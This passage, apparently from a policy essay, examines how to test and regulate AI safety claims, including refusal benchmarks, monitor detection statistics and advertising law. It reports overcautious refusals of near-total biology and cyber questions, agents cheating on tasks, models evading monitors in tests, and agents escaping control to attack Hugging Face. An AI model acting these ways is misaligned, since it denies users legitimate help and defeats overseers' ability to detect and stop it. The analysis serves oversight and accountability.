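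The choice of harmless prompts can completely change the measured rate of over-refusal. For Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates" of over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35 percent of tasks. Both accounts can be accurate because they cover different prompts. A person planning a holiday would rarely notice the safeguards, while a biology student could find the product nearly useless.

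A developer should therefore report over-refusal on at least two samples, one of ordinary traffic and one of harmless requests from fields near the forbidden topics. Few published tests report it on even one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measured only safety. Twelve reported safety and usefulness separately, three combined them in one score, and one explicitly measured over-refusal.

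Small changes in over-refusal matter because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. In a million requests, a safeguard that raises the refusal rate for harmful requests from 88 to 91 percent stops 30 more harmful answers. If it also raises over-refusal by half a percentage point, it blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 170 for each additional harmful answer it stops. That may be a good trade for questions about biological weapons and a bad one for insults, and a buyer can't judge it from the 91 percent figure alone.

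Measuring low rates also requires large samples. If a model refuses none of 300 independent harmless prompts, its true over-refusal rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

### Putting an interval on the gain

Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the invented refusal test, the basic calculation takes one line. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is

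SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

= √[(0.91 × 0.09)/1,000 + (0.88 × 0.12)/1,000] ≈ 0.0137.

The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 3 ± 2.7 points, or 0.3 to 5.7. The interval excludes zero, so the developer can call the gain statistically significant, although the true gain could be close to zero.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but testers often reword each request several times. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* turned 300 requests into 900 by adding two paraphrases of each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each rewording adds less information than a new request would.

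Suppose that each set of 1,000 prompts consists of 100 templates with 10 variants. Let ρ be the correlation between results within a template. It is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated prompts, and 1 if the model always treats them alike. With *m* variants per template, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 0.0137 to 0.0263, and the interval becomes −2.2 to 8.2 points. The data are now compatible with a safeguard that does nothing or makes the model slightly worse. As in the soap trials, the advantage would be unproven, though the data wouldn't rule it out.

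The correlation of 0.3 is invented but realistic. Miller reports that on a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. In the refusal example, the simple standard error is 48 percent too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40 to 60 percent too small, so the mistake seems common. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can avoid it by resampling whole groups of related prompts instead of single prompts.

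The developer needs more templates, because writing more variants of the same 100 barely helps. The 1,000 prompts in each set carry as much information as 270 independent ones (1,000 divided by 3.7), and even unlimited variants would not raise that number above 333.

It would also gain a lot by sending the same prompts to both arms. In the original design, one set might happen to contain easier requests, and the interval has to allow for that. With shared prompts the tester can look at each one and ask whether the safeguard changed the result. If *b* prompts get a refusal only with the safeguard on, and *c* only with it off, the standard error is

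SE = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*}.

If *b* is 50 and *c* is 20, the gain is again 3 points. For independent prompts, the standard error falls to 0.0083 and the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 4.6 points. If the prompts come from 100 templates and the differences have a within-template correlation of 0.3, the interval is −0.1 to 6.1. That includes zero, so even the better design doesn't quite support the claim. But the differences may be less correlated than the raw results, and with a correlation of 0.1 the interval is 0.8 to 5.2.

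These formulas also show how large the test should have been. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, the developer would need about 600 unrelated prompts if both arms used the same ones, or about 1,600 per arm if they used different ones. Either size is manageable for a company that can run the test in an afternoon.

### From refusals to completed harm

A refusal rate is a surrogate measure, like the count of bacteria on people's hands. A refusal prevents harm only if the person could not easily get the information elsewhere, would have understood it and would have acted on it. A three-point rise in the refusal rate could prevent a great deal of harm if the extra refusals go to the few people with the skill and intent to cause it, or none if those people get the information from a textbook instead. Yu and colleagues similarly note that halving a toxicity score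 does not necessarily halve the harm.

The amount of harm also depends on how many people use a product. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model because far more teenagers use it. They caution that the figures are not counts of actual harm.

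In an outcome trial, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to a model with or without the safeguard, give both groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and record how many complete it. The safeguard would have to treat the stand-in as forbidden, or the trial would not test the safeguard. A third group with only a search engine would show how much the model adds beyond search.

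The closest thing to this so far is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

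Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The largest difference on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group (risk ratio 1.25, interval 0.97 to 1.62).

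Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people finished. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI most likely gave a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. The result applies to models from mid-2025, which are well behind those on sale in late 2026.

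The trial can't show whether refusals protect anyone, because the developers had switched off the models' safety classifiers and no group used a guarded version. The comparison measures how much AI helps beyond the internet alone. This bears on the question indirectly, since a safeguard can't remove more help than the model would have given. If the models had been no help at all, even a perfect refusal rate would have prevented nothing in that laboratory. The interval is too wide to support either that conclusion or an advertised claim that refusals keep novices from gaining dangerous skills.

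A trial of a safeguard would need to be larger, with about 670 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in completions from 6.6 to 3.3 percent. About 200 per group would be enough if researchers chose a task of moderate difficulty, like cell culture, and looked for a fall from 69 to 55 percent. No company could do this for every new model. But a few such trials, using safeguards with different refusal rates, could show whether higher refusal rates go with fewer completed tasks, the kind of evidence the FDA never had for bacteria counts.

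## Testing a claim that monitoring catches misconduct

When a developer advertises that its monitor "catches 95 percent of misconduct", the figure is a detection rate, the share of bad behaviour that the monitor flags. A buyer can't judge that rate alone. A complete claim has to specify:

- which activity the monitor watches, and whether it sees the model's reasoning or only its actions
- what counts as misconduct
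- the detection rate, and the cases behind it
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags
- the time from the misconduct to somebody stopping it
- the coverage, which is the share of all activity on which the monitor runs

A monitor's detection rate can depend heavily on how the developer defines misconduct. AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of an attack by the company's own agents, reports that most of this cheating is simple, such as finding answers on public websites. If a developer counts every such shortcut as misconduct, easy cases will dominate its test, and a monitor could miss every serious case and still score 95 percent.

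It also matters whether a false alarm rate is measured per action or per session. An agent may take 50 actions in one session. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40 percent of harmless sessions of that length at least once.

Detection, coverage and response multiply:

share of misconduct stopped = share that occurs where the monitor runs × detection rate × share of correct alerts that someone acts on in time.

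With invented values of 80, 95 and 50 percent, the system stops 38 percent of misconduct. The first factor is the share of *misconduct* that the monitor covers, which can be very different from the share of activity it covers. If most misconduct happens in 1 percent of activity, a monitor that runs on the other 99 percent will miss most of it.

### A worked example with a million actions

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor runs on all of them, with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It raises

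0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alerts and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms,

or 10,094 alerts in total. Fewer than 1 in 100 of them are real. At five minutes each, one person would need about five months of full-time work to read them all.

The benefit that the developer can advertise depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Bad actions caught | A truthful advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | "Catches 95 bad actions that nobody would have noticed" |
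| Random review of 10,094 actions | About 1 | "Catches 94 times as many bad actions as spot checks" |
| Simple monitor with 90 percent detection and the same false alarm rate | 90 | "Catches 5 more bad actions" or "misses half as many" |

Random review is the baseline for how much misconduct reviewers would catch by chance if they read the same amount. Almost any monitor would beat it when misconduct is this rare. The last row should matter most to a buyer who could get the simple monitor for much less money.

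The comparison in the last row is fair only because both monitors have the same false alarm rate. If the simple monitor's rate were 0.1 percent instead, it would raise about 1,090 alerts, 90 of them real. Staff with time to read only 1,090 alerts would find all 90. With the other monitor, they would find about 10 if they picked alerts at random from its 10,094. In practice, many monitors score how suspicious each action is, so staff can start with the highest scores. The tester should therefore fix the number of alerts that people can review and compare how much misconduct they find with each monitor.

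Monitors in real use can raise far fewer alerts than this example suggests. In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. That is at most about 1 in 10,000. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the monitor in the worked example would raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of its alerts would be real. But a low alert rate doesn't show that a monitor detects misconduct well, because a monitor that misses misconduct can also raise few alerts.

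### How many planted cases a test needs

To measure a monitor's detection rate, testers need cases they know are misconduct. They usually plant these cases by inserting records of misconduct into the monitor's feed or by instructing an agent to misbehave.

A perfect score on a small number of planted cases proves less than it seems to. If the monitor misses a fraction *p* of bad actions, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

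*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a monitor that catches all 60 of 60 planted cases could still miss about 5 percent of cases. A developer that wants to advertise "catches at least 99 percent" needs about 300 cases with no misses. Variations on one trick add little evidence, as do reworded prompts in a refusal test.

Comparing two monitors takes more cases. In a test of 60, the difference between 95 and 90 percent detection is three cases, which could easily be luck. If both monitors examine the same cases, the tester needs about 150 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, assuming the better monitor catches everything the simple one does. If the monitors' misses are unrelated, the tester needs about 430.

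The false alarm rate is easier to estimate because harmless activity is plentiful. A sample of 10,000 harmless actions with 100 false alarms gives a rate of 1 percent, plus or minus 0.2 points. The sample should come from the activity the monitor will watch. Security researchers do many harmless things that look like attacks, so a rate measured on office work would badly underestimate how often the monitor flags their work.

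### Planted and natural incidents

Natural incidents, in which a model misbehaves without anyone asking it to, are more convincing than planted ones, but nobody knows how many the monitor missed. OpenAI tried to address this in its March disclosure. It said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had also found other incidents.

This is a sensible check because the employees' reports are a second, independent detector. If their reports were a random sample of all misconduct, the share that the monitor also flagged would estimate its detection rate. But employees are likely to notice conspicuous cases, which are probably also easier for a monitor to catch. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few reports. A monitor that flagged all of 10 reported cases could still miss a quarter of such cases.

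OpenAI also said that no real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which it reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Either no agent schemed or the monitor missed it, and it is impossible to tell which from natural data alone. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, so the 1,000 alerts include both planted and natural cases, which a developer should report separately.

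Planted cases have the opposite problem. The tester knows exactly how many there are, but they may not resemble what a model does on its own. OpenAI found that its Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but acknowledges that this finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the models to do so. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because the first measures the ability to evade monitoring and the second measures how often the model breaks rules in the company's tests. An advertisement that quoted only the second would omit a weakness that could become serious if a later model evaded monitors without being instructed to.

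The best planted cases are probably copies of real incidents with the details changed, plus some in which the agent is told to hide what it is doing. Testers should keep these cases from whoever tunes the monitor. They should also plant them at a low rate among ordinary activity, without warning the staff who answer alerts. A person who has just dismissed 200 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert even if it is real, and a test in which half the cases are bad will not reveal this.

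### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The natural baseline for a monitor that reads the chain of thought is the same monitor reading only the actions. OpenAI published research on this comparison in December 2025 and has included such comparisons in its system cards since the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) call the difference between the two monitors "uplift". They want developers to report results for each type of threat, using a monitor that sees only actions, one that sees only reasoning and one that sees everything. In their audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026, they found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported results for different levels of access, and that Anthropic had compared monitors with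 and without access to reasoning on a test of covert sabotage. The three companies used different tasks, conditions and measures, so a reader can't use these figures to rank them.

*Uplift* has to appear alongside the results used to calculate it. Davies and Bearman point out that it can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitors have become better at judging actions. It can also grow because the baseline has become worse. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their internal calculations through the same layers several times, which lets them do more work without writing it down. The baseline monitors, which saw only the final answers, did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning. On some tasks, increasing the number of loops in a small model called Ouro-1.4B-Thinking also reduced the baseline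 monitor's performance more than that of the others, which widened the gap between them.

The researchers looked at examples to find out why. Each prompt contained a cue that could influence the answer. With more loops, the model's reasoning still mentioned the cue, but its final answers sometimes became shorter and left it out, even though the instructions had asked for a brief explanation. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't treat them as evidence that the model was hiding anything.

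These tasks probably overstate how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. A short answer contains little evidence of misconduct, but an agent that deletes files or copies passwords leaves plenty in its actions. A developer that sells monitoring for agents should measure the benefit on agents' work.

A detection rate can also go out of date when the developer releases a new model. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Full-context" means the monitor saw both reasoning and actions, which is the best case for the monitor. Sol's detection rate therefore would not show how well monitoring works on Astra. Google DeepMind has also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than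 its earlier models, though it still considers the reasoning readable and informative.

Davies and Bearman's proposed disclosures would improve on current practice, but their detection indicator is only the share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitor. Without a false alarm rate, a monitor that flagged everything would look perfect. They also leave coverage out of their scope, and coverage was what failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

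### California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit is about how OpenAI supervises its own experiments, and much of it concerns disputed claims about monitoring. Earlier suits by Florida and eight other states are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told users and the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage. The state calls these statements misleading, but it makes its allegations "based on information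 and belief" and still has to prove them.

According to the complaint, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the filing puts the number of agents at about 700. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

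OpenAI had already acknowledged the attack and published a technical report on it in August. The company's timeline supports part of the state's case. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reported this decision. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, but it resumed the evaluations two days later. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

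The state and OpenAI differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own security alert started the investigation on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to the attack and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring either never detected the attack, if the state is right, or detected it about eight days after the break-in began, if OpenAI is right. Dated alerts and messages should show which account is correct.

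OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning. Before the attack, they ran on many of its most advanced training runs and on a significant majority of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in question, so even perfect detection would have caught nothing there. The June alert was a different failure, because a tool flagged the activity and staff let it continue.

If OpenAI promised "constant oversight" of these sessions, the missing monitors are good evidence against that claim, and the state needs no baseline or detection rate to show it. OpenAI could answer that other security tools were running, since they raised the alerts. "Robust monitoring" is vaguer, and a court might treat it as puffery. The state paraphrases the assurances in the introduction to its complaint, so much will depend on OpenAI's exact words and on whether readers would have taken them to cover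 unreleased models as well as products on sale.

OpenAI has made its own claim about how the attack would have differed if its current reasoning monitors had been running. It says they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed the attack quite openly in their reasoning, and some called what they were doing unauthorised.

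But it is a weak test of the monitors. In its review of the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, it has passed a test on the case its developers used to tune it. Hundreds of agents took part, but they shared messages and methods, so this is much closer to one natural incident than to hundreds. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate with the claim. Paging the security team also doesn't guarantee that an attack will be stopped, as the June alert showed.

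OpenAI has since changed its rule for responding to the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which removes the discretion that on-call staff used in June. The new rule will work only if severe alerts are rarely false, because a team that has to pause its experiments several times a day will look for ways around it.

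A simpler safeguard might also have prevented much of the trouble. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. In the invented example, a reduction of that size would leave one bad action in a million, and the monitor would catch about one more bad action for its roughly 10,000 false alarms. The result is preliminary and comes from one kind of evaluation, and instructions may do little to stop a model that is trying to deceive its developer. Still, a fair test of a monitor should include this safeguard in the baseline.

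California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim is about the danger of OpenAI's testing, so the state could win it even if it loses the argument over advertising. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

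In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as replying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. The point about other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than its competitors', but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's public claims about its monitoring were true.

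The state also disputes the company's transparency. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the filing, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the gap between them is a fair reason to question the company's disclosures. The number of incidents is a poor measure of the company's monitoring, because a developer with better monitors will find more incidents, and a developer with no monitors could truthfully report that it had detected none.

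## Requiring proof before a claim may be advertised

In its suit, California asks a court to decide whether OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring were true, long after OpenAI made them. Most advertising law works this way. Even the reasonable-basis rule, which requires advertisers to have evidence before they publish a claim, doesn't require them to show it until the FTC asks. A few laws are stricter, forbidding a claim until the seller has run a particular kind of trial or a regulator has approved the wording. American courts have upheld such conditions for pomegranate juice and tobacco, and the European Union (EU) imposes one on health claims for food. None of the main AI laws sets such a condition for safety claims.

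### How far the First Amendment protects advertising

A US law that holds back a claim until someone proves it restricts speech, so it has to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts judge limits on advertising by a test that the Supreme Court set out in 1980, in a case about a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities such as Central Hudson. The Central Hudson test begins with whether the advertisement is misleading or concerns something illegal. If so, the government can ban it. If not, the government has to show three things:

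1. It has a substantial interest in restricting the advertisement.
2. The restriction directly advances that interest.
3. The restriction is no more extensive than necessary.

The last part is less strict than it sounds, because later decisions require only a "reasonable fit" between the aim and the method. The government doesn't have to choose the mildest rule available.

The first question is whether an unproven claim misleads people. If a judge accepts that it does, the seller loses, and the government doesn't have to justify anything else.

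### One trial for pomegranate juice

From 2003 to 2010, POM Wonderful advertised its pomegranate juice and supplements as a way to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. By 2010 the company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) explained for the federal appeals court in Washington that the problem was which results the company chose to advertise.

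To support its heart disease claims, POM relied on a study of 19 patients. A measure of plaque in the neck arteries fell by up to 30 percent in the ten who drank the juice for a year and rose by 9 percent in the nine who drank none. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, randomly assigned people to juice or a placebo drink and found no significant difference in this measure. The company delayed publication of the largest trial until 2009. In 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on a campaign of seventy advertisements that featured the small study and its 30 percent figure.

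The prostate cancer study had no comparison group. The researchers followed 46 men who drank the juice after treatment, and found that a blood marker of tumour growth took 54 months to double instead of 15. But the lead researcher acknowledged that this slowing is common after surgery or radiation, whether or not the patient drinks juice.

Researchers measured erectile dysfunction with two questionnaires. A single unvalidated question gave a nearly significant result (p = 0.058), while a validated set of fifteen questions showed no significant effect (p = 0.72). POM advertised the first result and left out the second.

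The FTC filed its complaint in September 2010. In January 2013 the commissioners found the advertisements deceptive and ordered POM to have at least two randomised controlled trials with significant results before claiming that any food or supplement treats or prevents a disease. The FTC's lawyers had wanted POM to get FDA approval first, but the commissioners rejected that requirement. In January 2015 the appeals court cut the requirement to one trial.

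The court reasoned that POM's earlier claims had misled people because no such trial supported them, so requiring one trial for future claims was closely tied to preventing more deception. POM objected that trials are expensive and that it is hard to "blind" a fruit. Srinivasan pointed out that the company had already paid for several blinded juice trials. If another cost too much, POM could make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its evidence.

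The court rejected the FTC's demand for a second clinical trial because the FTC had barely explained why it wanted one. Under the FTC's order, a single large trial would not have been enough even if every expert found it conclusive, and consumers might never have heard about a supplement that worked. The FTC's own experts had asked for two trials only for the heart disease claims. The court did not rule out a two-trial requirement in other cases. Earlier decisions had accepted such a requirement for claims that one painkiller beats another, because pain is subjective and comparing two treatments makes it even harder to measure.

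This reasoning suits some AI claims quite well. "Our safeguard reduces self-harm" is a claim about cause and effect, like POM's claims. If the FTC found that a developer had made it without support, it could reasonably require a controlled comparison before the developer made it again. The FTC would have to justify requiring a second, independent test separately, and could point out that models sometimes recognise tests and that developers choose the attacks used in them. Cost would matter less than it did for POM, at least for refusal tests.

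The weakness of this route is that the burden of proof moves to the seller only at the end of the case. The FTC first had to prove that POM's advertising was deceptive, which took more than four years from complaint to appeal. The order covers only POM, its affiliate and three named individuals.

### Permission to call tobacco less harmful

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a tobacco company can't market a product as less harmful than other tobacco products until the FDA authorises it. The company must first show that the product, as people use it in practice, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco.

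The Act uses the existing tobacco market as its baseline, not a population that uses no tobacco. The population requirement accounts for people who would otherwise have used no tobacco. Suppose a new product carries half the risk of cigarettes and 1,000 smokers switch to it completely. If 1,000 people who would never have smoked also take it up, the harm to them cancels the benefit to the smokers. Advertising a chatbot as safe for children could have the same effect if the chatbot were safer than its rivals but the claim led schools that had used no chatbots to introduce them.

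A company that claims only that its product contains less of a harmful substance, or none, has an easier route. If proving that the product reduces disease would require long-term studies, the company may rely on evidence that a reduction is reasonably likely. It must show that the product contains substantially less of the substance and that users don't take in more of other harmful substances. It must also test the claim on consumers to check that they don't take it to mean the product is less harmful overall, and keep studying the product's effects after it goes on sale. These rules are probably the best existing model for regulating advertised refusal rates. They would let a developer advertise a surrogate measure, but only after checking that parents don't take "blocks 95 percent of jailbreaks" to mean that the chatbot is safe.

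Tobacco companies have challenged these rules twice in the appeals courts and lost both times. In *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA*, Judge Clay (2012) upheld the limits on marketing reduced-risk products. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2012), the court considered a "less risky" claim inherently misleading if the product reduces harm to one person by shifting it to others.

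The second challenge came from e-cigarette makers. In *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Pillard (2019) rejected it on two grounds. The first avoids the Central Hudson test because the government may use a seller's words as evidence of what is being sold. For example, a seller who calls a copper bracelet an arthritis cure makes it a medical product. Calling an e-cigarette safer than cigarettes likewise puts it in a class of products that need approval, and selling it without approval is illegal whatever the label says.

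The second ground was that the rule would pass the Central Hudson test anyway. The e-cigarette makers suggested two milder alternatives. One was a disclaimer, but Congress had found that people misread claims of lower risk even when the advertisement included one. The other was for companies to keep their evidence on file for inspection, with the FDA acting after sales began. Pillard objected that this would leave the government to investigate an open-ended list of chemicals, though the manufacturers knew far more about their own products. The FDA's action would also come too late for anyone already addicted.

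In practice, authorisation is slow and rare. Swedish Match won the first authorisations in October 2019 for General snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* shows their renewal in November 2024. By then the FDA had issued 16 authorisations, 13 of them to affiliates of one company, according to Philip Morris International's *FDA Reauthorizes Swedish Match’s General snus as a Modified Risk Tobacco Product* (2024). Authorisations also expire. Tobacco Reporter gives December 2026 as the end date for one granted five years earlier to a brand of low-nicotine cigarettes.

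The largest recent group covers 20 ZYN nicotine pouches, which the FDA authorised on 30 June 2026. The approved wording begins "Using ZYN instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk" and then lists six diseases (HCPLive, 2026). The claim uses cigarettes as its baseline, so nobody should take it to mean that the pouches are harmless. The FDA concluded that the claim was accurate, that consumers understood it and that allowing it would benefit the population.

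Some of the evidence for the ZYN claim came from Swedish snus, which people use in a similar way and which delivers similar amounts of nicotine. Similarly, AI developers would want to rely on tests of an earlier model. This is riskier with AI because a new model can respond differently to the same safeguard, as the decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests.

Requiring approval before a safety claim may be advertised would probably be too slow for AI models. The FDA took two years to review a claim about ZYN nicotine pouches, in addition to the more than five years it took to authorize their sale, according to Capital Region Chamber's *Philip Morris International Announces Landmark FDA Decision for ZYN* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 within about six months. If a regulator took two years to review each claim, few people would still be using the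 model by the time the claim was approved.

### Health claims on food in Europe

The EU applies prior approval to a much larger market. Under Regulation 1924/2006, a company may not make a health claim about a food unless the European Commission has authorised it. The applicant bears the burden of proof, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives an opinion before the Commission decides. EFSA assesses whether the food or ingredient is well enough defined, whether the claimed effect is beneficial, and whether the evidence shows that the food or ingredient causes that effect.

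In the first round, national governments forwarded about 44,000 claims, which the Commission condensed into 4,637. Applicants withdrew 331 of these, and the Commission put 1,548 claims about plants and herbs on hold. EFSA assessed the other 2,758 by the middle of 2011. In May 2012 the Commission authorised 222 claims and rejected more than 1,600. The approval rate was higher than these totals suggest, because many of the 222 combine several similar entries. EFSA's opinions were favourable for about one entry in five.

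The Commission was supposed to finish that list by January 2010 but was more than two years late. For a new application, EFSA normally has five months to give its opinion, but the Commission's decision can take much longer. The glucose manufacturer Dextro Energy applied in 2011, and the Commission refused its application in January 2015.

The plant claims are the closest European parallel to the three soap ingredients still under review. Transitional rules let companies keep using many of these claims until a decision is made, and they have been waiting for more than a decade. Designers of an approval scheme for AI claims should decide at the start what happens to claims already in use, because in both cases the sellers had little reason to want the review to end.

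Approval also doesn't guarantee a useful baseline. Some authorised claims state the comparison, such as the claim that a drink with certain sweeteners raises blood sugar less than drinks that contain sugar. But a company may also state that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system if its product contains enough vitamin C. EFSA accepted this claim because the vitamin's role in the body is well established. Nobody had to show that people who already eat enough fruit and vegetables fall ill less often when they consume the product. The approved claim is true, but it can still mislead in much the same way as "antibacterial".

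European courts have given regulators more freedom than American courts would. In *Deutsches Weintor* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on claiming that a wine's low acidity made it easy to digest. The court reasoned that even if the claim was correct, it was incomplete because it left out the dangers of alcohol. EFSA agreed that the science supported Dextro Energy's claims about glucose, but the Commission refused them because they would encourage people to eat more sugar. The EU courts upheld the refusal in 2016 and 2017. An American regulator would have great difficulty justifying the suppression of a true claim for that reason under the Central Hudson test.

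### What would carry over to AI

A US law requiring approval before a developer could call its chatbot safe would be harder to defend than the tobacco rule. Both sides in *Nicopure* accepted that nicotine products are addictive and dangerous as a class, and Congress had decades of evidence that the industry had misled people about risk. Chatbots have many harmless uses and a much shorter history. The copper bracelet argument would not help either, because it requires an existing approval system that the claim would trigger, and chatbots have none.

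Other parts of the reasoning apply better to AI. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and most buyers can't compare the safety of two chatbots on their own. Pillard also distinguished a Supreme Court case about marketing to doctors, because e-cigarette advertising reaches ordinary people, including adolescents. By the same reasoning, a rule for advertisements aimed at parents would be easier to defend than one for technical claims aimed at companies that build on a model. System cards are harder to classify. If a court treated a system card as a research report rather than advertising, the card would receive stronger protection than the Central Hudson test gives.

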